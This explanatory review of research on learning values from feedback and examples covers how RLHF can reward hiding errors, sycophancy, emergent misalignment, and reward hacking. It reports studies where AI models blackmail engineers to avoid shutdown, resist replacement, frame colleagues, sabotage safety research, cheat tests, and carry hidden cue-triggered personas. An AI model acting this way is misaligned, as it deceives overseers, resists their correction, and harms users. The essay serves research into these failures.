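With these numbers, RLHF would train this assistant to hide its errors unless the rater assigned a hidden failure a probability above 5/6, or about 0.83. Ordinary suspicion isn't enough, because the rater also has to allow for the possibility that the assistant never tried. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if the rater knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its consequences, but raters usually look at the log because they don't know the policy.

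### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call the assistant's behaviour deceptive inflation. Compared with the best policy, it makes the rater overestimate the result more and looks better to the rater. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

Their other type of failure is overjustification, in which the assistant keeps the rater from underestimating it but achieves less as a result. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did and has no time left to discuss what to do next.

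Overjustification can happen in the software example if the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a log without any mention of CUDA hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver. Its true value is 1, but the rater values the resulting log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging the errors is worth −2.5, both in reality and to the rater. RLHF would therefore train the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, only to show the rater that it isn't hiding anything.

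A trusting rater can cause problems too. In another example, the log normally mentions the second package only if its installation fails. If the rater is 90% sure that a log without errors means success, the assistant can skip the installation and let the rater assume it worked. If the rater is only 10% sure, the assistant produces a long report that the rater would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal according to RLHF must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both under three conditions: each state always produces the same observation, the policy is not optimal in reality, and the best policy is not optimal according to RLHF. The proof does not show how much value is lost. It also assumes that raters are noisily rational and calculate expected values, although Lang and colleagues expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

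### What a model of the rater's beliefs can repair

If the learner knows what the rater believed, it can learn from mistaken ratings. When a robot only puts its hand in front of a ball, but a rater praises it because they think it grasped the ball, the robot should infer that they value grasping and try to grasp the ball next time. Standard RLHF would instead reward the robot for putting its hand in front of the ball.

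Lang and colleagues show that a correct model of the rater's beliefs narrows down the possible values but may leave some ambiguity. The rater would make the same choices if the values of possible events changed by amounts that average to zero under the rater's beliefs after every observation.

This matters in the software example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. Suppose a rater who sees a success considers the two cases equally likely, and both are really worth 11. The rater would make the same choices if success with error messages switched off were worth 22 and ordinary success were worth 0, because the average is still 11. A learner that learned these values would go on hiding errors, even though its model of the rater was correct. In the example where the log normally mentions only failures, the ratings do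 determine the values.

The researchers tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF chose the wrong action in all four, while a variant that accounted for the rater's beliefs chose the right one in three. Ambiguity caused the remaining failure. It was also present in one of the three successes, which the researchers therefore consider lucky. The problems were tiny, and the learner was told exactly what the rater believed.

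If no ambiguity remains, a sufficiently small error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. But it is hard to specify what a person believes about everything a computer might have done. Lang and colleagues suggest it would be more realistic to model people's expectations about the features they care about, such as whether the ball is in the hand. Other options are to combine many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who see everything, or to let raters question the system about what happened. Questioning the system would require a way to get truthful answers from it, which is an unsolved problem.

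The learner may also observe only part of the situation. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that a language model receives a user's words and clicks but not their goals, beliefs or mood. Two conversations can end with the same message even though the users want different things. A reward model that uses only the latest message can't distinguish them, so their learner infers the user's hidden state from the history.

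### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Raters' mistaken beliefs can encourage it. Suppose a rater is 90% sure of a false claim, and values a correct answer at 1 and an incorrect one at 0. An answer that repeats the claim is worth 0.9 to them, and one that denies it is worth 0.1. If β is 5, the rater will prefer the false answer 98% of the time. More ratings from people with the same misconception would make the reward model more confident that the false answer is better.

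A learner that knew what the rater believed could conclude that the rater values correct answers, and give a correct answer. But a rater who just likes agreement would make the same choices. As with the person who might think the rug is slippery, the learner needs to see what happens when the belief changes. If the rater checks the claim, learns it is false and then prefers the accurate answer, they probably care about accuracy.

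Lang and colleagues cite further evidence that training on ratings can lead models to mislead people. They say two studies from 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen and colleagues and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison and colleagues, provide detailed evidence of deceptive behaviour that emerges when raters have limited time or see only part of what happened. They also cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which found that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. That finding alone doesn't show that ratings caused the deception, which can arise in other ways.

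### Learning without feedback that is always right

Even a rater who sees everything will sometimes make mistakes, and so will anyone who tries to correct them. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, starts from this problem in *Learning Normativity*. By normativity, he means what one should do. His main example is language. Children learn to speak correctly from people who make mistakes, from corrections that are sometimes wrong, and from grammatical rules that have exceptions. These are all evidence of correct usage, but none of them defines it. Someone can also become a better writer than their teachers, which would be impossible if success meant imitating them exactly.

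Demski's first requirement is that a system be able to learn even though any single piece of feedback may be wrong. One technique he considers is virtual evidence, in which a person states how strongly their feedback supports a conclusion but not how probable the conclusion should become. For example, an owner might say they are four times as likely to complain if the rug is off limits as if it isn't. A complaint would then raise the robot's probability that the rug is off limits from 0.5 to 0.8, and later evidence could lower it.

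He also wants systems to be able to reinterpret earlier feedback and revise what they learned from it. A system might discover, for example, that someone's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means unusual and sometimes means bad. Systems should also retain information when their concepts change. If a system stops dividing plants into fruits and vegetables, it should not lose everything it learned from labels that used those words.

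This makes it hard to give the system a fixed measure of success. Designers who can't write down what people value might have the system learn it, but then they need to specify how it should learn. If they have it learn that too, they face the same problem one level up. Demski proposes a single learner that can improve at every level and apply lessons from one level to others.

Demski's third main requirement is feedback on the reasoning that leads to an answer. A person may notice that a system is reasoning about how to manipulate its rater even when its answer is fine. He wants this feedback to apply to the whole process, including the part that processes the feedback. Otherwise, that part could have faults that nobody can correct.

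The system would also need to generalise from such feedback. Suppose it considers four hypotheses equally probable, two of them harmless and two involving the same kind of manipulation. If a person rules out one of the manipulative hypotheses, ordinary Bayesian updating raises the probability of each remaining hypothesis from 25% to 33%, including the other manipulative one. Demski wants the system to become more suspicious of that one instead. To do this, the system would need to learn what makes a hypothesis bad, and people would need to understand its reasoning well enough to give it examples.

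Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman reviewed the proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. They consider it a thought-provoking description of a difficult class of problems, but they object to the language example. They argue that journalism and fiction have different and sometimes conflicting standards, so a system can't come closer to a single ideal of correct language and could only become better than people at many separate tasks. They also say that the proposal doesn't define "feedback" or "process", or explain why its requirements matter for safety, though they note that Demski addressed safety in a later post.

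Their most serious objection is that no proposed way of handling the endless levels is satisfactory. Learning what people really mean by their feedback restates the problem, because the system would have to learn this from more feedback it can't fully trust. A single learner for all levels might rely on a general rule, such as preferring simple explanations, but something would still have to judge whether it applied the rule well. A system that examines its own reasoning would depend heavily on its initial assumptions, and two such systems might reach different conclusions about the same feedback.

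Demski's first attempt uses quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the best few per cent of a set of fairly safe options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. This limits the damage from a faulty score. But according to the review, he concludes that the design doesn't meet the requirement for reinterpretable feedback and may not allow feedback on reasoning either. The reviewers don't think a research agenda needs to have solved these problems. Even a learner that can reinterpret all of its feedback needs some initial assumptions about what feedback means, just as a learner that watches people's behaviour needs assumptions about how they plan.

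## What do language models infer from the examples they are trained on?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of writing. Most of the people who wrote that text weren't trying to teach the model anything. Developers then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on a much smaller set of example answers. No one tells the model at either stage which features of an example matter.

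### Text as a demonstration

For a model that only writes, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Choosing a token always adds it to the end of the text, so every transition probability is 1 and the probability of a text depends only on the writers' choices. Predicting text is therefore behavioural cloning with millions of teachers. The model still learns facts about the world, but only through what the writers chose to say. The sentence "This rug never slips" might come from an inspector who tested the rug or from a shop that wants to sell it. An inspector is more likely to give a measurement next, while a shop is more likely to give a price. To predict what comes next, the model has to infer from the rest of the text which kind of writer it was. But where a belief and a wish lead to the same words, the model can predict those words perfectly without distinguishing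 the belief from the wish.

The dynamics matter again once the model uses tools. For example, the model may choose the command that runs a program's tests, but the computer determines the output, such as a report that two tests failed.

A model may also learn how to talk about a situation without learning how to act in it. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models against harmful behaviour almost entirely on conversations without tools. In tests with fictional companies, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to the gap in the training. Adding descriptions of tools to the training conversations substantially reduced such behaviour, even though the tools did not help with the users' requests.

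### What an example answer can teach

A model fine-tuned on answers such as "I prefer cream cheese to Brie" could learn several things, and different tests would reveal them.

| What the model may learn | From the cheese answer | A test |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour | Choose cream cheese when someone asks about cheese | Ask similar questions about cheese |
| A fact | Cream cheese is cheaper, if the writer seems thrifty | Ask about prices, and argue against the answer |
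| An aim | Favour whatever most people can afford | Offer choices about other things, such as art or transport |
| A persona | Be a thrifty character in general | Ask about unrelated matters, including the model's name and opinions |

A persona here is a character, with its own opinions and habits, that the model adopts when it answers.

Researchers studied ambiguous aims in game-playing agents before they studied them in language models. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often ignored the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, because nothing in training distinguished that goal from the intended one.

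In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can be taught the aim behind its examples before it is trained on them. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first model favoured affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

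A model can learn a persona from examples that contain nothing harmful. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions behind those 90 answers all asked for an unusual format. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that when they asked such models their name in this format, 31% of the responses mentioned Hitler. The models also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with his life.

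### Insecure code

The best-known case of a model learning more than its examples show comes from another 2025 study by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the models praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

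The main test used eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do with one wish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and about 65% when the prompt resembled a programming task.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the same users received secure code. In the other, the answers contained the same insecure code as before, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither dataset led to broad misalignment. Since the second dataset contained the same flawed code, the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for a class explains the answer without malicious intent. Similarly, the infants who watched an adult press a lamp with her forehead may have used a blanket around her shoulders to explain her puzzling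 action.

But Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment in this control. They trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on the class dataset and asked the eight questions with and without a statement that the user was preparing materials for a class and had legitimate purposes. Almost no answers were misaligned without the statement, but 7.1% were with it. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers either way. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

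They found the same pattern in models that developers might think they had repaired. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: insecure code for a class | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1: secure code | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
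| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0 | 0.41% |

In the last three rows, the cue was only an instruction to write the answer inside a piece of Python code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered ordinary questions safely, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the poisonous fish recipes would have little reason to test that prompt.

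### Giving a reason for the bad example

In the class control, changing the request changed what the model learned from the same answer. Inoculation prompting uses this effect. Developers who can't remove an unwanted behaviour from their training examples add an instruction that asks for the behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When they added a sentence about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

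They then used the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One was the insecure code, another contained cheating answers to tasks, and the third contained statements of unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The sentence greatly reduced misalignment with all three, and the models still learned the specific behaviour in each dataset. For the insecure code, a prompt that described subtle errors in the code also worked. A similar prompt that only mentioned writing code did not, so it isn't enough for the training prompt to differ from the one used after training.

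In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four other problems. In one, they trained Qwen 2 7B only on programs that passed the visible test by returning a fixed value. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. In another, they trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which the user was always right, which also taught it to agree with wrong answers. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

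Inoculation can also hide a trait instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt (a general instruction at the start of a conversation), most of the models rarely or never named Hitler. With the training instruction, they named him almost every time, compared with 31% for models that had received no inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in some of the inoculated models.

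### When a model learns from its own cheating

A model can also learn from its own actions if training rewards them. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned such tricks in the company's programming environments. The researchers described the tricks in a prompt or in training documents, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the models when their programs passed the tests.

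The models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. They cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged research on AI safety and reasoned about harmful goals. Further training on human ratings removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model used tools. Inoculation prompting, in which the prompt presents the cheating as acceptable, worked better. The models still cheated, but misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

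Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation held up better in Anthropic's experiments than in their own because Anthropic's models learned from answers they had produced themselves under the same prompt, and reasoned before answering. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, repeating the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the examples reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Their experiments used only supervised training, though, so they don't show how often such prompts still trigger misaligned answers in Anthropic's models.

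The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the Anthropic study with public models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families learned to cheat in most runs when the prompt described the tricks, but did not consistently become misaligned. In one test, a trading assistant can expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. One small Olmo model did this in 65% of trials, but it averaged 12.8% across all the tests. Most of the listed models scored lower. In one setting, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

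*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. The model was given 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. It learned to cheat nearly every time, and its misalignment rose in evaluations that included opportunities to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. A prompt that called the cheating acceptable prevented this rise, a benefit that Golechha and colleagues had not been able to measure in their models.

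Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model this reason in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 documents arguing that reward hacking helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. The model appeared to accept this. It defended the view in debates, applied it to related questions and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had cheated without first being trained on these documents.

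### An inferred intention or an easy trait?

One of the two main explanations for these results is that the model infers what kind of writer would produce the examples. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.01 that the writer wants to harm the user. When nobody has asked for insecure code, a harmful writer would produce it 50% of the time and a well-meaning one 2% of the time. A single unrequested example raises the probability that the writer is harmful to 0.20, and a second raises it to 0.86. If a teacher asks for insecure code for a class, either kind of writer would supply it 90% of the time, so the probability stays at 0.01.

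The other explanation, suggested by Tan and colleagues, is that an inoculation prompt makes the example less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change broadly. In the calculation above, the model gives the unrequested code a probability of about 0.025 and the requested code 0.9. If the answer is a single choice, the usual training method pushes it up in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so the push is about ten times as strong for the unrequested code. Training then changes the model in whatever way most easily makes the answer more probable, which may be to make it express a broad trait such as malice.

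Both explanations predict the result of the class control. Tan and colleagues use both, since they also suggest that the model perceives malicious intent in the examples and that the prompt accounts for that intent. It is harder to believe that the model perceives malice in answers that express a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos. Those answers may instead strengthen a contrarian character that the model already associates with odd tastes.

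Other evidence supports the second explanation. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues checked, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to protect better against it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen 2. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, but they still worked as inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also cite work that found directions inside models corresponding to misaligned personas, and work in which fine-tuning produced the broad form of misalignment by default.

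The class-like prompt in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment is a problem for the first explanation. If the model had learned that insecure code is innocent when it is for a class, mentioning a class should not make the model malicious. It could have learned that people who insist their purposes are legitimate are often lying, but that wouldn't explain why an instruction to avoid unexpected characters brings back the Hitler persona. A simpler explanation is that the model associates the trait with features of the prompt, including superficial ones.

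Jose and Stastny's result is hard to explain with either account in its simplest form. Their documents gave the model an innocent reason for cheating and also made it start cheating sooner, so cheating should have been less suspicious and less surprising. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it. When they used documents to create a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views.

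The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a third possibility, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. But erosion alone would not explain why training on the same code does much less damage when someone in the examples requests it for a class.

### Do reasons help good examples too?

If the reason for a bad example changes what a model learns from it, explaining good examples might help too. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 in situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined similar opportunities. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

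Enlarging this set of examples to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%. The same improvement came from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant faced no temptation itself but advised a user who did. The model trained on this advice also did better in a broader set of tests. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate was 19%. Since rewriting can improve an answer in many ways, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

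Li and colleagues separated the examples from the explanations. They trained two models on documents about why an AI should accept being replaced, and then on ordinary conversations that followed the principles in those documents. In the test, each model worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced. The table shows how often each model took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
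|---|---|---|
| Without the documents or conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents and the conversations each did much worse alone. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Li and colleagues also compared three sets of principles with the same five rules. Adding the reasons for each rule improved behaviour, but so did adding detailed subrules of the same total length. Reasons were better at stopping the models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the reasons.

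Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for conditions under which such documents fail. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that favours fairness or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter and cost later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That rate fell to 13% when 164 of the examples, or 2%, showed the assistant violating the charter to choose the cheapest crew.

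This sensitivity may be sound inference. The aim of saving money fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter fails to explain 164 of them. If an assistant following the charter would break it by mistake once in a hundred choices, each of those 164 examples would favour saving money by about a hundred to one. Together they would outweigh any reasonable starting assumption in favour of the charter. The sensitivity is still a practical problem, because real training data probably contains a few bad examples, and the change didn't show in conversation, where the model's answers still described the charter accurately and stated a preference for following it.

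Rules that the examples never demonstrated were also hard to teach. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. Documents about the whole charter raised the rate at which GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses from 19% to 53%, but raised Gemma 3 27B's rate only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the clauses without showing anyone following them. In a separate experiment with an invented programming language, the models followed the undemonstrated rules less often after fine-tuning than before.

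OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also reports mostly negative results. The effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model learned to reason, and documents about aligned AI made little difference in realistic tests. Baines and colleagues caution that companies may have better methods than the public ones they used, and that they ran most of their conditions only once. So far, reasons seem to help most when the later examples agree with them and demonstrate them in a wide range of situations.

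### Recovering a language model's reward

If models don't reliably describe their aims, an auditor might try to infer those aims from their behaviour. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) proposes using inverse reinforcement learning to interpret what a model has learned from training on ratings.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tests this in a case where the original reward is known. It trains a reward model to score how toxic a comment is, uses that model to fine-tune a language model, and then applies IRL to the fine-tuned model's outputs. Comparing the inferred reward with the original shows which of the original's properties IRL has captured, a check that an auditor would not have for a model with an unknown aim.

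*IR³* (2026) uses IRL to look for reward hacking, by comparing a model's responses before and after training on ratings. It assumes that training has made each response y to a prompt x more or less probable according to its reward:

π_after(y | x) = π_before(y | x) × exp R(x, y) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

R(x, y) = log π_after(y | x) − log π_before(y | x) + log Z(x)

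Suppose a user asks whether a rug is slippery. Training raises the probability of "I haven't tested it" from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of "It's perfectly safe" from 0.4 to 0.1. The first answer's reward is then 2 log 4, or about 2.8, higher than the second's. To avoid calculating Z, the method mixes one response from the trained model with several from the earlier version, and trains a separate network to pick out the trained model's response. The network's scores serve as the reward.

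*IR³* acknowledges that several reward functions can lead to the same policy. In the formula above, adding the same number to the reward for every response to a prompt doesn't change the policy, so the scores can't be used to compare rewards across prompts. A bigger problem for auditing is that the data may not separate the aims that matter. If every program that passed its tests also worked, a reward for passing tests and a reward for working programs would explain the model's choices equally well. An auditor couldn't tell whether Baines and colleagues' model was following the charter or saving money without finding voyages on which the two conflicted. An auditor who asked the model trained on poisonous fish recipes only ordinary questions would see only harmless answers and would infer the reward from those.
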